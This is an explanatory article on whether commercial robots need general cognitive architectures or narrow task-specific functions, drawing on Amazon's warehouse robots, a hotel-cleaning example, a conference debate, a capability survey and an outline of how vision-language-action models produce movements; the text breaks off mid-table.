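# When Commercial Robots Need General Cognitive Architectures Rather Than Narrow Functions

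## Narrow functions and general cognitive architectures

Commercial robots are machines sold to do physical work, such as welding car bodies, vacuuming floors or moving goods between bins. Most do only one task. A panel hosted by the Stanford Robotics Center attributed this to engineers designing many of these robots for narrow tasks and controlled environments. Large AI models have reopened the question of how long robots will stay this specialized.

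The argument for general cognitive architectures starts with jobs made up of many activities, where the outcome of one changes what the others must do. In places not arranged for a machine, the possible outcomes multiply. If a job has ten activities and each can end in three ways, it has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible courses, and an engineer who links ten separate functions by hand must decide in advance what the robot should do in every course that matters. Past some point, the argument goes, the robot needs a single system that perceives, remembers, plans, acts and learns across the whole job. Many in the industry expect such a system to arrive all at once. McCormick and Beard (2026), in *Many Small Steps for Robots, One Giant Leap for Mankind*, call this the Giant Leap view: enough data and computing power will yield robots that can walk into any room and do as they are told. Beard, who runs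 the robot maker Standard Bots, thinks this is the predominant view and has bet his company against it.

The opposing claim is that real jobs allow far fewer courses of action than the arithmetic suggests. Most pairs of activities do not affect each other. Where they do, an engineer can often fix their order, and the building's owner can remove much of the variation by changing the building. A machine built for one task will then do it faster and more reliably than a general machine, and an ordinary program or a person can coordinate several such machines to complete a job. On this view, when a robot seems to need a general mind, it is usually because nobody has analysed its job properly.

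Both sides can accept the same facts about welding arms and vacuum cleaners. They disagree about how many interactions remain in a job once someone has simplified it, and that question has to be answered separately for each job.

### Terms for the job and the system

A narrow function is a capability built for one activity under stated conditions. The roboticist Bram Vanderborght owns a robot vacuum, a robot lawnmower and a window-cleaning robot, and finds each excellent at its one task. But the vacuum cannot climb to the next floor, and if he forgets to open a door, that room stays dirty. The vacuum is still working properly in that case, but an open door is one of the conditions it was built for.

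An activity is a part of a job with its own goal. For a robot that cleans hotel rooms, making the bed is one activity and wiping the basin is another. For a warehouse robot that moves items between bins, an activity might be picking one item out of a bin. Activities interact when the result of one changes what another must do. If the hotel robot strips the bed and finds a stained mattress cover, making the bed now includes fetching a clean cover. If it finds a guest's earring in the sheets, it should not go on to put them in the laundry bag. The warehouse robot's activities also interact, for example when lifting one item buries the next, but there are fewer of these interactions and the robot can see most of them in the bin in front of it.

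The same movement can also be right in one activity and wrong in another. *Rethinking What It Means to be "Safe" for Generalist Robots* (2026), a research workshop announcement, describes a robot helping with a meal that must not break an egg while shopping but must break one to make an omelette. An egg-handling function without information about the wider job cannot get both right.

A robot's surroundings can be structured, semi-structured or unstructured. Structured surroundings are arranged to stay the same for the robot, as on a car line where each chassis stops at the same spot in front of the welding arm. Semi-structured surroundings vary within known limits. The warehouse robot's bins, for example, have standard sizes and positions, but their contents change. Unstructured surroundings are not arranged for the robot, as when a humanoid enters a stranger's flat. A hotel room fits none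 of these categories neatly, because the hotel knows where the bed is but not what the guest has left on it.

A cognitive architecture is the fixed organisation of perception, memory, decision, action and learning that a system uses for all its tasks. The term comes from attempts to model the human mind. *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2016) examined 84 architectures and found that most surveys treat an architecture as a blueprint for intelligence, a proposal about how a mind represents things and what procedures work on those representations. Soar, one of the best-known architectures, stores facts as symbols and applies if-then rules to them. A hotel robot with a cognitive architecture would record the stained cover in a memory available to every later activity, and would plan all its activities by the same procedure.

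The survey also contains two warnings for buyers who rely on the phrase. First, a working system may have more or fewer abilities than the architecture it is built on. Rosie, an agent built on Soar, has a perceptual system that Soar lacks, and many agents show only some of the abilities described for their architecture. Second, some architectures are narrow. Kotseruba and Tsotsos list one, ARDIS, that is designed for the visual inspection of surfaces. Generality therefore has to be shown separately. A sensible test, which they report from John Laird, a developer of Soar, is whether the system changes as it develops and uses what it knows to perform new tasks.

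### Policies and how robots acquire them

A policy is a program, usually a trained network, that turns what the robot senses into movements. A task-specific policy does this for one task. A robot foundation model is a policy that developers train on data from many robot tasks and then use as is or adapt. *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes two types that recur in current work. A vision-language-action model (VLA) produces actions from images and a written instruction. A world-action model (WAM) ties its actions to a prediction of what the robot will see next.

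Policies of these kinds learn largely from demonstrations, which are recordings of a task done properly. These are often made by teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance while a computer records the movements. MacMagazine's *Apple estuda treinar robôs com vídeos de humanos gravados pelo Vision Pro* (2025) calls this expensive, slow and hard to scale. The study it reports avoided some of the cost by combining 1,500 teleoperated demonstrations with 26,000 first-person recordings of people using their own hands. Researchers make such efforts because data is scarce. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, estimates in an abstract for ICRA's *Plenary Sessions* (2026) that the data behind a contemporary model of images and text equals roughly 100,000 years of physical experience, which is far more than any fleet of teleoperated arms provides.

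Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on data from one task or one robot, such as a few hundred recordings of one hotel's beds. Transfer is success with objects, places, tasks or robots that were absent from the training data. Apple's HALO system is an example of transfer between places. *Apple umieścił Maca mini w chińskim robocie. Wyleczył domowe maszyny ze ślepoty* (Spider's Web, 2026) reports that Apple trained HALO in 1,000 computer-generated homes, and that a humanoid running it then succeeded in 91% of 360 trials in real interiors that were new to it.

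Zero-shot means attempting a task without demonstrations, training or practice on it. Companies use the word more loosely. LiberAI (2026) counts a task as zero-shot if its world-action model saw no *robot* demonstrations collected for that task. The model learned mostly from recordings of people, and the definition allows those recordings to show the same task. The difference matters to a buyer because somebody has to pay for any recordings a new task needs.

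### Body, training and mind

A robot can have a general body, a general training method or a general mind without having the other two, but arguments about general robots tend to conflate them. A general body can physically do many kinds of work, and a humanoid is the usual example. A general training method produces one model from data on many robot tasks. A general mind is one system that plans, remembers and learns across tasks, which is what a general cognitive architecture is supposed to provide.

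Humanoid robots have bodies that can run, dance and turn somersaults, but Spider's Web points out that they often do so by repeating exact sequences of movements practised in controlled conditions. Goldberg makes a related point in Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?*, saying that a robot that does backflips or outruns people over a half marathon may still be far less dexterous than they are. The same humanoid may do useful work when a teleoperator controls it, but the operator then supplies the general intelligence.

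Physical Intelligence's VLA π0.5 has general training, but it can run on a body that is far from general, a single arm with a two-finger gripper. It is doubtful that such a model amounts to a general mind. *ACE-Brain-0.5* (2026) argues that VLAs control movement very well, but that training mainly on recorded actions limits their perception of space, their reasoning over long tasks and their ability to judge their own work. The paper promotes a rival model, which is a reason for caution, but these limits are plausible for a system trained mostly on short movements.

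GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general AI model, is the best-known recent example of something like a general mind controlling simple hardware. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* describes how an OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge. After five iterations, it had produced an impressive painting. Astra only partly meets the definition. It plans and corrects itself within a task, but what it retains for the next task depends on the harness, the software that connects it to the robot. It also stops for seconds at a time to work out its next movement.

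Combining two of the properties does not guarantee competence either. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports a test by the firm Artificial Analysis in which nine general AI models took turns directing a simulated humanoid. All nine steered it through a warehouse without touching the packages, but none got any laundry into a washing machine, and 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher put only five dishes in the rack. Grasping was the persistent problem, and neither a humanoid body nor a capable planner automatically brings manual skill. In ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck*, one roboticist says that a finished general robot brain would be only about a fifth of the way to having any real effect on the world.

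Companies already pursue the three properties separately. Chef Robotics' *The Case for Verticalized Embodiments in Physical AI* (2026) predicts that robots will increasingly share their intelligence while their bodies stay highly specialised. If that is right, a hotel could one day use robots with general intelligence without having any humanoids.

### Two meanings of "generalist"

Robotics papers commonly call a VLA a generalist because one model covers many tasks. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues, 2026), an Apple study of general AI models that direct robots, calls VLAs specialists because their makers build them only to control robots. It uses "generalist" to mean a model such as Claude or Gemini. Both usages are reasonable, because a VLA covers a wider range of tasks than a welding program but a narrower range than a model that also writes software.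 *ACE-Brain-0.5* uses both descriptions in one passage, referring to "generalist manipulation policies" and then calling such models "specialized for manipulation".

The ambiguity can reverse the meaning of a headline. "Generalists beat specialists" may mean that a VLA outperformed policies trained for one task each, or that a general AI model outperformed the VLA. From here on, VLAs and WAMs are called robot foundation models; Claude, Gemini and GPT are called general AI models; and a policy for one task is called task-specific. "Generalist" and "specialist" appear only where a source uses them, with the source's meaning explained.

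### The IROS 2026 debate

IROS, one of the largest robotics conferences, met in Pittsburgh from 27 September to 1 October 2026. Smith (2026) announced in *What's coming up at #IROS2026?* that the programme would include a debate on whether robots should be generalists or specialists. Goldberg moderated with Andrea Bajcsy of Carnegie Mellon. Nancy Amato, Toshi Fukuda, Matthew Mason and Yu Sun spoke for specialists; Georgia Chalvatzaki, Katerina Fragkiadaki, Philipp Wu and Huazhe Xu opposed them.

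Mason (2026) records the moderators' definitions in *Should robots be generalists or specialists?*. A generalist can do everything humans can do, and does not yet exist. A specialist performs specific tasks reliably and rapidly, and already works in factories and warehouses. This third sense of "generalist" applies to the whole robot and is far more demanding than the other two. The definitions also leave a wide gap between generalists and specialists. A machine that could clean any hotel room and do nothing else would fall well short of the moderators' generalist, yet it might still need everything described in the claim under examination.

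Mason asked the audience to picture a space of all the tasks one might ask a robot to do, with each robot occupying a region of it. A welding robot's region is small, and a human-equivalent robot's is large. Animals have regions too. The octopus's region overlaps with the human's, but each animal has abilities the other lacks. Wanting all robots to be generalists means wanting every small region erased, which Mason compared to wanting all animals to be human. Evolution fitted species to niches, and he expected engineers to do the same with robots. He concluded that some robots should be generalists and that the right mix of generalists and specialists depends on the application. In a kitchen, the cook is the generalist, and the dishwasher and rice cooker are specialists.

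Mason's kitchen example is a better argument than his animal example. Robot makers can copy software from one machine to a thousand at almost no cost, which species can't do with their abilities, so the pressure that keeps ants and octopuses different is weaker among robots. The kitchen is an arrangement that people already pay for. But it relies on a cook to notice that the rice is done and the plates are still dirty, and someone or something has to do that when no cook is present. The picture of regions leaves this out, because a region can contain both bed-making and basin-wiping without showing whether the robot can let one affect the other. Mason also treats the generalist as a humanoid throughout, so his argument bears more on bodies than on minds.

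His recap covers only his own three minutes. Geordie Rose, co-founder and former chief executive of Sanctuary AI, argues for general robots in the company's *The Case for General-Purpose Robots Over Special-Purpose Robots*. Rose concedes that a special-purpose solution will always be better at its specific problem, but he compares general robots to computer processors. Early computers sometimes did a single job, such as computing bomb trajectories, and the first general processors were worse at any one computation than a dedicated machine would have been. General processors still won because buyers wanted computers that could do many things and, outside a few niches, did not choose on raw performance.

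Rose says the main difficulty with his analogy is that a processor works in a stable, engineered world and a robot does not. People can avoid this problem for special-purpose robots by arranging their environments, but they can't do this for a general-purpose robot. He defines a general-purpose robot as one that can do any work a person might reasonably be expected to do, and infers that it needs a human-like body as well as human-like intelligence. The more tasks we ask of it, the more it must sense, remember and understand as we do. When he wrote, Sanctuary's prototypes did real work under the control of teleoperators, whom the company called "pilots" and whose demonstrations were meant to teach the system to work alone.

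The argument that breadth requires memory and understanding is the strongest part of the essay, and it does not depend on the humanoid body. The processor comparison is weaker than Rose allows, because a slow general processor still returned the right answer, while a clumsy general robot drops plates. A hotel that cleans the same forty rooms every day also gets little from a machine that could drive a truck. Sanctuary has an interest in the argument, since it builds humanoids. Its current chief executive, James Wells, sounded more cautious in May 2026. Web Summit's *Humanoid vs purpose-built* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a panel, reports that he said humanoids still lacked the performance for widespread use and put viability three to seven years away.

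Like Mason, Rose expects special-purpose robots to remain important alongside general-purpose ones. Neither gives a way to tell which kind a particular job needs.

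## Describing the job and reducing what it demands

To tell which kind of robot a job needs, a buyer has to describe the job in more detail than its title gives. The description should list the activities, note which ones affect how others must be done, and record how much the surroundings vary between occasions.

Amazon has published an unusual amount about moving items between bins. It keeps goods in fabric pods, which are tall canvas bookcases on metal frames, and small wheeled robots carry the pods to stations at the edge of the storage area. At some stations, robot arms that Amazon calls Vulcan do the work. There are two designs, one that puts items into the pods and one that takes them out. *Vulcan Pick*, by Park, Kulick and colleagues, describes the job of taking items out. The robot pulls back the elastic bands that stop goods from falling out of a bin, finds the item a customer has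 ordered, and moves it onto a conveyor. It then closes the bands, and other machinery confirms the item's identity and puts it in a box.

That makes six activities, and most of the interactions are effects of earlier activities on later ones. Half-opened bands obstruct the extraction, and a careless extraction drags out a neighbouring item. What happens in one bin rarely affects the next. A bin typically holds two to eight items from a stock of millions of products. Correll, Bekris and colleagues (2016) called such surroundings semi-structured in *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge*, a review of a contest for robots that took items from shelves.

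A hotel room contains far fewer kinds of object than a warehouse, but a robot has to do more kinds of work there. Cleaning the room can be divided into ten activities, from checking the room to vacuuming the floor. If each activity takes about six actions, such as lifting a pillow or pulling off its case, the whole job takes about sixty. What the robot finds during one activity, such as a stained mattress cover, often affects another.

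### Counting the cases

The earlier figure of 59,049 applies if each of the ten activities can start in one of three conditions and every combination needs its own response. The bed, for example, might have a clean mattress cover, a stained one or none. If no activity affects another, an engineer has to write only 30 responses, three per activity. An eleventh activity adds 118,098 responses if every combination needs its own, but only three if the activities don't interact. Even twenty activities need only 60 responses if they never interact, so a job becomes too large to engineer case by case mainly because of interactions between activities, not the number of them.

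Real jobs fall between these extremes. If the right response in an activity depends on its own condition and on the results of k other activities, that activity has 3ᵏ⁺¹ cases. The table applies this rule to a plausible set of dependencies in the hotel room. The last column shows the number of cases after the hotel changes some of its working rules.

| Activity | Activities whose results change it | Cases | Cases under new rules |
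|---|---|---|---|
| Check the room | None | 3 | 3 |
| Collect the rubbish | Check | 9 | 3 |
| Strip the bed | Check | 9 | 3 |
| Make the bed | Strip | 9 | 9 |
| Clean the toilet | None | 3 | 3 |
| Clean the basin and shower | Check | 9 | 3 |
| Replace towels and toiletries | Basin and shower | 9 | 3 |
| Wipe the surfaces | Check, rubbish | 27 | 9 |
| Restock the drinks tray | None | 3 | 3 |
| Vacuum the floor | Rubbish, strip, wipe | 81 | 3 |
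| Total | | 162 | 42 |

Only ten of the 45 pairs of activities interact here, which gives 162 cases. Half of these cases are for vacuuming, because three other activities can each leave something on the floor. The hotel can remove those interactions by having the robot put used linen and rubbish straight into bags and always vacuum the whole floor last. If the robot replaces every towel and toiletry each time, the state of the bathroom no longer affects that activity either. The most useful change is to send the robot only into rooms whose guests have checked out, and to have it call a housekeeper if it finds anything left behind. It then continues only in rooms without belongings, so the check no longer affects how it does anything else.

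That leaves 42 cases, which an engineer could write and test by hand. By the same rule, the six bin activities need 48 cases if each depends only on the one before it.

The hotel's new rules would not work in rooms where guests are staying another night. Almost all of these rooms contain belongings, so the robot would call a housekeeper almost every time. Whether hotel cleaning needs a general architecture therefore depends partly on which rooms the hotel gives the robot.

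### Rare combinations and hidden interactions

Even when many activities interact, most combinations rarely occur. Suppose each activity in the hotel room starts in its ordinary condition 90% of the time and in each of two unusual conditions 5% of the time, independently of the others. Then 93% of rooms have at most two unusual conditions, and these rooms account for only 201 of the 59,049 possible combinations. Allowing a third unusual condition covers 98.7% of rooms with 1,161 combinations. In a hotel with forty rooms, the robot would encounter a combination outside that set about once every two days.

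In practice, unusual conditions occur together. A party leaves the bed, the floor and the bathroom in a bad state at once, so more rooms will have many problems than this calculation suggests. But the hotel does not need a separate plan for each combination, because calling a person is the right response to nearly all of them. If one of the three possible conditions for each activity is a reason to call, calling covers 58,025 combinations and leaves 1,024.

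Good design can also hide an interaction inside one part of the system. When the hotel robot finds a stained mattress cover, its bed-making function needs only the information that the bed requires a clean one. The function that strips the bed can keep the details of how the stain got there and how the robot found it.

Amazon's engineers did something similar in hardware. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes the Vulcan design that fills the pods. A person stowing a book often slides it against the other books to make room. The robot instead pushes the existing items aside with a thin aluminium plank, then feeds in the new item with conveyor belts built into its gripper. Because the plank makes the space, the new item has much less contact with its neighbours.

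The remaining interactions still cause failures. In 100,000 attempts, the robot succeeded 90.7% of the time when it could put an item into free space, but only 66.7% when it first had to sweep other items aside. It also failed to open the bands completely on 4.8% of stows, which caused 19% of the cases where an item fell to the floor.

A deeper weakness of the counting argument is that the number of combinations depends on how finely someone describes the job. If we count the hotel room's sixty actions instead of its ten activities, again with three conditions each, the number of combinations rises from 59,049 to about 4 × 10²⁸, although the room is the same. So this number can't measure how hard a job is. It is more useful to count the interactions that still need different responses after someone has simplified the job.

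The argument is stronger for cases that nobody has listed. A rule to call a person works only if the robot detects that something is wrong. When an item doesn't fit and Amazon's stowing robot keeps hold of it, the failure only wastes time. Hudson and colleagues found that the robot often drops items for similar reasons, but in those cases it doesn't detect the lack of space and carries on, so a person has to clear up. A hotel robot that bags an earring with the sheets has also failed to detect a problem. A broad understanding of rooms and belongings would help it, even in a job with few interactions, though a good detector for small objects might be enough.

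### Rearranging the surroundings

Robot vacuum cleaners can keep to one function because their owners simplify the job. Hereid (2022), in *Why household robot servants are a lot harder to build*, points out that owners have to clear cables and small furniture from the floor because even the best of these machines can't.

Amazon rearranged whole warehouses. In 2012 it bought Kiva Systems, whose low robots drive under a shelf, lift it and carry it to a worker. Huxiu's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026) explains that this let Amazon automate carrying without first solving how to grasp individual products. The robots follow a grid of markers on the floor, and a person at the station works out how to pick up a book or a bottle of shampoo. By October 2026 Amazon had more than a million robots, most of which moved things around, but only a few thousand arms that could handle products or packages directly.

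An arrangement that suits one machine can make work harder for the next. The fabric pods save space, but Fortune (2025) reports that robot arms tended either to make an emergency stop at the soft barrier or to smash through it. Vulcan needed force sensors and separate equipment to hold back the elastic bands. Amazon also spreads products almost at random among the bins. According to Huxiu, this makes it less likely that several stations will need the same pod at once, but other goods may hide the item a robot has to find.

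### Dividing the job among machines

A company that can't simplify an activity may still be able to separate it from the others. Amazon describes a warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, that uses eight robotic systems. According to Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026), Hercules and Titan carry shelves at the company's sites, Robin lifts packages out of piles, and Sparrow refills partly empty containers. Cardinal packs parcels into carts, and FreightWaves' *Robots drive $10B Amazon investment for European fulfillment centers* reports that Proteus takes those carts to the loading dock. Each machine needs little information about the others, because it usually just leaves a container in a known place. Amazon coordinates the mobile robots separately, using a set of models named DeepFleet, which it says have cut the fleet's travel time by 10%.

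Amazon divides the work within a single station too. Hudson and colleagues chose specialised manipulators over fewer, more general ones because the specialised ones could work in parallel and each would be more reliable at its task. One device turns the item to the right angle, another holds the bands open, and an arm inserts the item. A wall of 32 slots holds other items, so the robot can choose another if one doesn't fit the bins on a pod.

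In March 2025 this system stowed 224 items an hour, against 243 for people on the same floor, although people were faster at moving items around inside a bin. Nine years earlier, the best robot in Amazon's contest handled about 100 items an hour against 400 for a person, according to *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016* (2016). The two tests are too different to measure progress precisely, but robots came close to human speed at stowing without a single system that could also do the rest of the warehouse's work.

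Amazon has also tried to merge its machines. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) announced Blue Jay, a system that coordinated several arms and was meant to do the work of several robots at one station. By late February 2026, Amazon had stopped using it in its operations. BGR's *Amazon Quietly Abandoned Its Robot Innovation* attributes this partly to Blue Jay being difficult and expensive to make and partly to its poor fit with the warehouse's workflow. Blue Jay combined hardware more than cognitive functions, so its failure is weak evidence against general architectures, but it does suggest that merging machines can create more problems than it solves.

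### Restricting the work and handing over exceptions

Vulcan does only part of the work at a pod. Amazon uses it mainly for the top rows, which people reach with a stepladder, and for items just above the floor. The company estimates that Vulcan can handle about 75% of the types of item in its warehouses. A person removes damaged goods and unsuitable items, such as liquids, before the stowing robot receives anything.

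For picking, software examines images of each bin and sends human workers the requests that look too difficult for the robot. Park and colleagues introduced this check partly because of the "endless combination possibilities" of items in a bin. This is a practical answer to the counting argument. The engineers built a test for which combinations the robot should attempt, instead of writing a response for every combination or building a system that could reason about all of them.

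Stretch, a Boston Dynamics robot, has a narrower job. It unloads heavy cardboard boxes from containers and puts them on a conveyor. It appears to do this faster than people, according to *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey from the research organisation Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026). It is autonomous only while unloading, so an employee has to bring it to the right place first.

Handing exceptions to people has drawbacks too. Huxiu reports that 6,561 requests passed the eligibility check and reached Vulcan's picking stations between January and March 2025. The robot tried to extract 5,157 of the items and succeeded with 4,690, which is 90.9% of its attempts but only 71.5% of the requests. About 19.4% of requests went to people because the robot could not deal with the bands or plan a safe extraction. When planning failed, another robot had to carry the pod to a human station, and such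 extra trips can add to congestion.

When a robot fails to handle an exception, the failure can affect the rest of the warehouse. A hotel would have a milder version of this problem. If the robot stops halfway through cleaning a room, the housekeeper who takes over needs to know what it has already cleaned.

Better robots will reduce the number of exceptions, but Amazon does not expect to eliminate them. Barchart quotes Aaron Parness, who led the team that developed Vulcan, as saying "I don't believe in 100% automation".

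### Where simplification fails

These methods work best when someone controls both the place and the work. At home, few people would rearrange their lives around a robot. Rivière and Denain point out that nobody would want to retrain one whenever they bought new pans or moved the furniture. Hereid adds that homes have stairs, narrow passages, high shelves, and people and pets who walk past while the robot is working. He proposes handling the complexity of housework with more special-purpose machines, but a home has no conveyors to connect them, so someone still has to carry the laundry from the basket to the washing machine and then to the wardrobe.

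Construction changes the building site as it proceeds, since each new wall alters where machines can go. The site manager can't keep the site the same for a robot without stopping work. Companies can still divide the job into steps, and specialised robots already do some demolition, bricklaying and surveying. Rivière and Denain think fully automating such steps would be major progress even if nobody automated the whole job.

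Old buildings limit what an owner can rearrange. Hudson and colleagues note that ceiling height and the load the floor can bear restrict the size of robot a warehouse can install. An old hotel may have narrow bathrooms and a different layout on each floor, and widening forty doorways would be a large project for one machine.

When products change often, a restriction based on a list of accepted items soon goes out of date. Vulcan avoids part of this problem by identifying products from a few existing images, so engineers need not model each one by hand. But a trained system can also become outdated when its makers change it. Hudson and colleagues raised their stowing rate by about 7% with a model that predicted which attempts would succeed, but they had to keep collecting new training data as they developed the robot's behaviours. Rivière and Denain report the argument that more general robots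 could let smaller manufacturers automate work that would never justify the cost of a custom assembly line.

New products mostly add variation within an activity and may not change how activities interact. A factory that changes its products every week needs a robot that can learn new parts quickly, but the robot doesn't necessarily need to plan and remember across many kinds of work.

### Driverless taxis and variation within one function

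Driverless taxis suggest that variation alone does not make a general system necessary. The Business Times' *Beyond the backflipping humanoid*, written by an investor at Vertex Ventures, treats driving as the standard example of a job in semi-structured surroundings. Waymo, the most mature company in the field, provides about half a million paid rides a week across 11 American metropolitan areas. Its cars meet different streets, roadworks, weather and drivers, but they only have to drive. Waymo has not had to build a machine that can also do unrelated jobs, such as carrying luggage upstairs or cleaning the seats.

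Lanes, signs and rules make driving easier by limiting much of the variation on roads. Some factors still interact. For example, whether a car should change lanes depends on both the distance to the car ahead and whether another driver is giving way. But all these factors feed into decisions about steering and speed, and little from one ride matters in the next. A driverless car needs closely connected perception, memory and planning for only one function, so a job can require an integrated system without requiring a general one.

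Waymo still restricts the work it accepts. According to The Business Times, it paused expressway rides for two months in 2026 while waiting for a software update, and independent forecasters expect it to miss its year-end target of a million rides a week.

The investor applies the same reasoning to washrooms. Cleaning one involves several tasks and no two have the same layout, but the investor argues that a company can eventually train its robot on every kind of washroom because the job is finite. Vertex invests in robots for jobs of this kind, so it has an interest in the conclusion. The argument is convincing for differences in layout but less so for interactions, because a robot trained on every kind of toilet and floor still has to avoid mopping its way into a corner. A hotel bathroom has few such interactions, and a fixed order of work deals with most of them.

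### Epoch AI's survey of what robots can do

Rivière and Denain surveyed what robots could do as of February 2026. They chose 14 tasks from industry, households and navigation that had economic value, involved skills with other uses and had enough evidence to assess. For each task, they assessed the best-performing robot, whatever its shape, on reliability, speed, cost and how well it adapted to new places and objects. They counted only autonomous robots, which excluded most industrial machines because these follow scripts or have human operators. They then placed each task at one of five levels.

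| Level | Meaning | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have done only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown individual skills under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Validated in lab | Robots have shown most of the required abilities with reasonable reliability | Sorting packages; folding laundry; tidying a bedroom |
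| Pilot deployment | Robots do real work in a limited area or role | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
| Production deployment | Robots do the task commercially, with proven value | Picking and placing varied items; manoeuvring underwater |

Their main finding about manipulation is that companies have deployed it commercially mostly for simple tasks in controlled places. Warehouse picking works because a company can design the surroundings around the robot. Navigation has spread to less controlled places, partly because a small error in position rarely matters when a robot crosses a room but can ruin a grasp.

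The highest rating for manipulation looks generous. The task requires more than 99% reliability with items of widely varying weight and fragility, and Rivière and Denain base their reliability estimate on interviews with roboticists. Hudson and colleagues reported that Vulcan succeeded in 85.9% of its stowing attempts. Even excluding failures that only wasted time, 4.8% of attempts ended with a dropped item, damage or some other defect. Vulcan may have improved since then, but in October 2026 Infobae still described it as working in Spokane and Hamburg, with wider use due in 2027. Stretch is fully available commercially, but it moves cardboard boxes and doesn't have to handle fragile items such as bags of crisps.

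The survey's ratings have not been revised since February, so some may well be out of date. Denain and Rivière (2026) returned to robotics in April with *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, but they assumed a large leap in capability and asked how quickly factories could then build the robots.

Several of the 14 tasks overlap with cleaning a hotel room, though none is that exact job. Robots from Physical Intelligence had made beds and put clothes in baskets, and the company claimed success in homes absent from the training data, though the robots often failed at the first attempt. No robot had shown that it could close a rubbish bag or remove one from an indoor bin. Robots from DYNA Robotics had folded more than 200,000 towels for commercial clients in three months. The towels were simple and uniform, so a hotel could benefit from sending its towels to such a machine without putting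 robots in its rooms.

Kitchen cleaning is the closest the survey comes to testing whether robots can combine activities. Rivière and Denain thought loading a dishwasher and cleaning a countertop were each close to "validated in lab". They rated the whole task lower because no single robot had done both and also put the clean items away. Combining the activities may be difficult, or perhaps no company had yet made a serious attempt.

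## Choosing how each skill is made

After a buyer has simplified a job, the robot needs a skill for each remaining activity. An engineer can program the skill, train a task-specific policy for it, or adapt a robot foundation model. One robot can have skills made in all three ways.

Programming suits movements that an engineer can work out in advance, such as the sweep of the plank that Amazon's stowing robot uses to make room in a bin. A program needs no demonstrations, and when it fails, the engineer can usually find out why. But few engineers could write down how a bedsheet will fold when a robot pulls one corner.

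A task-specific policy instead learns by copying people. In behaviour cloning, the most common method, people record demonstrations and a network learns to reproduce the movement they made in each situation. The TRI LBM Team (2025) at the Toyota Research Institute says in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* that this can produce complex behaviour from hundreds to thousands of demonstrations, but that the policies are brittle when the task or place changes. Some skills need fewer demonstrations. Kadam and Parsa's survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) mentions a two-armed system that learned fine movements from 50.

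Adapting a foundation model also requires demonstrations, but the model starts with what it learned from other tasks.

| Method | Data for the new skill | Time | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program it | Measurements of the robot, objects and place | Short for a fixed movement, longer with each extra case | Robotics engineering |
| Train a task-specific policy | Often hundreds of demonstrations or more | Recording, then a full training run | Teleoperation, machine learning, testing |
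| Adapt a robot foundation model | Fewer demonstrations | Recording, then a shorter training run | The same, unless a supplier handles the training |

Recording hundreds of demonstrations takes less time than it might seem. The Toyota group's real-robot demonstrations averaged about 37 seconds, so 300 would take about three hours, plus the time needed to put the objects back. If making a hotel bed took three minutes, 300 demonstrations would take 15 hours. A company that needs one skill can spare that time, so the recording time a foundation model saves matters most when a robot needs many skills or its tasks keep changing.

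### How a VLA works

A VLA starts as a vision-language model, a network that has learned from the web to describe pictures and answer questions about them. Its developer then trains it on recordings of robots. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe how Physical Intelligence's model controls a wheeled robot with two arms:

1. The model receives camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "clean the bedroom".
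2. It writes a short subtask, such as "pick up pillow".
3. A smaller network called the action expert uses the images and the subtask to produce an action chunk, a short sequence of target positions for the arms and grippers and speeds for the wheels.
4. The robot executes the chunk, or in many VLAs only the first part of it, and the cycle starts again with new images.

The Toyota group's model has only a small language component, so it is not a full VLA, but its timing illustrates step 4. It predicts 1.6 seconds of movement, and the robot carries out the first 0.8 seconds before the model predicts again. Executing more of each chunk gives the model longer to compute, but the robot reacts later if the pillow slips.

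In π0.5, the action expert receives the subtask but not the original instruction. An earlier event can therefore affect a movement only if its effects are visible or the subtask mentions it. This is a problem for hotel work, because a basin the robot has disinfected looks the same as one it has only rinsed. Kadam and Parsa report that most VLAs use only current input, although some newer ones keep a record of recent images.

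### Flow matching

There is often more than one good way to make a movement. A robot can reach around a bedside lamp on the left or on the right, but the average of the two movements would hit the lamp. Flow matching, the method π0.5 uses to produce its chunks, avoids this problem by starting from random numbers and turning them step by step into one complete movement.

During training, let A be the list of numbers that describes a recorded chunk, and let N be a list of random numbers of the same length. The training program picks a number s between 0 and 1 and mixes the two lists:

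X = sA + (1 − s)N

The action expert, F, receives X and the context c, which includes the images, the joint positions and the subtask. Training adjusts F to make this error as small as possible on average:

‖(N − A) − F(X, c)‖²

F therefore learns to estimate the difference between the random numbers and the recorded movement. Black and colleagues combine the error in this estimate with a second error for text, so that the model also learns to write subtasks.

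When the robot is working, there is no recorded chunk to copy. The sampling loop sets X to a new list of random numbers and repeats one step ten times:

X ← X − F(X, c) / 10

The step subtracts because F estimates the random numbers minus the movement. Suppose the right movement is a single number, 0.6, and the random starting point is −0.2. The difference is −0.8. With a perfect estimate, each of the ten steps subtracts a tenth of that, which adds 0.08, and the last step ends at 0.6. In the lamp example, the random starting point helps determine which way round the arm goes.

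Other VLAs produce movements differently. RT-2, the first of them, wrote actions as text. Some recent models directly predict the numerical values for a movement. Kadam and Parsa describe this method as the fastest and well suited to narrow fine-tuning. It could suit a robot that repeats one task all day.

### How a world-action model differs

A VLA learns which movement fits what the robot sees, and a WAM also learns to predict what the robot will see next. *What Matters in Designing World Action Models* (Tang, Wang et al., 2026), a study led by Samsung researchers, divides the possible training into four objectives.

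| Objective | What the model receives | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
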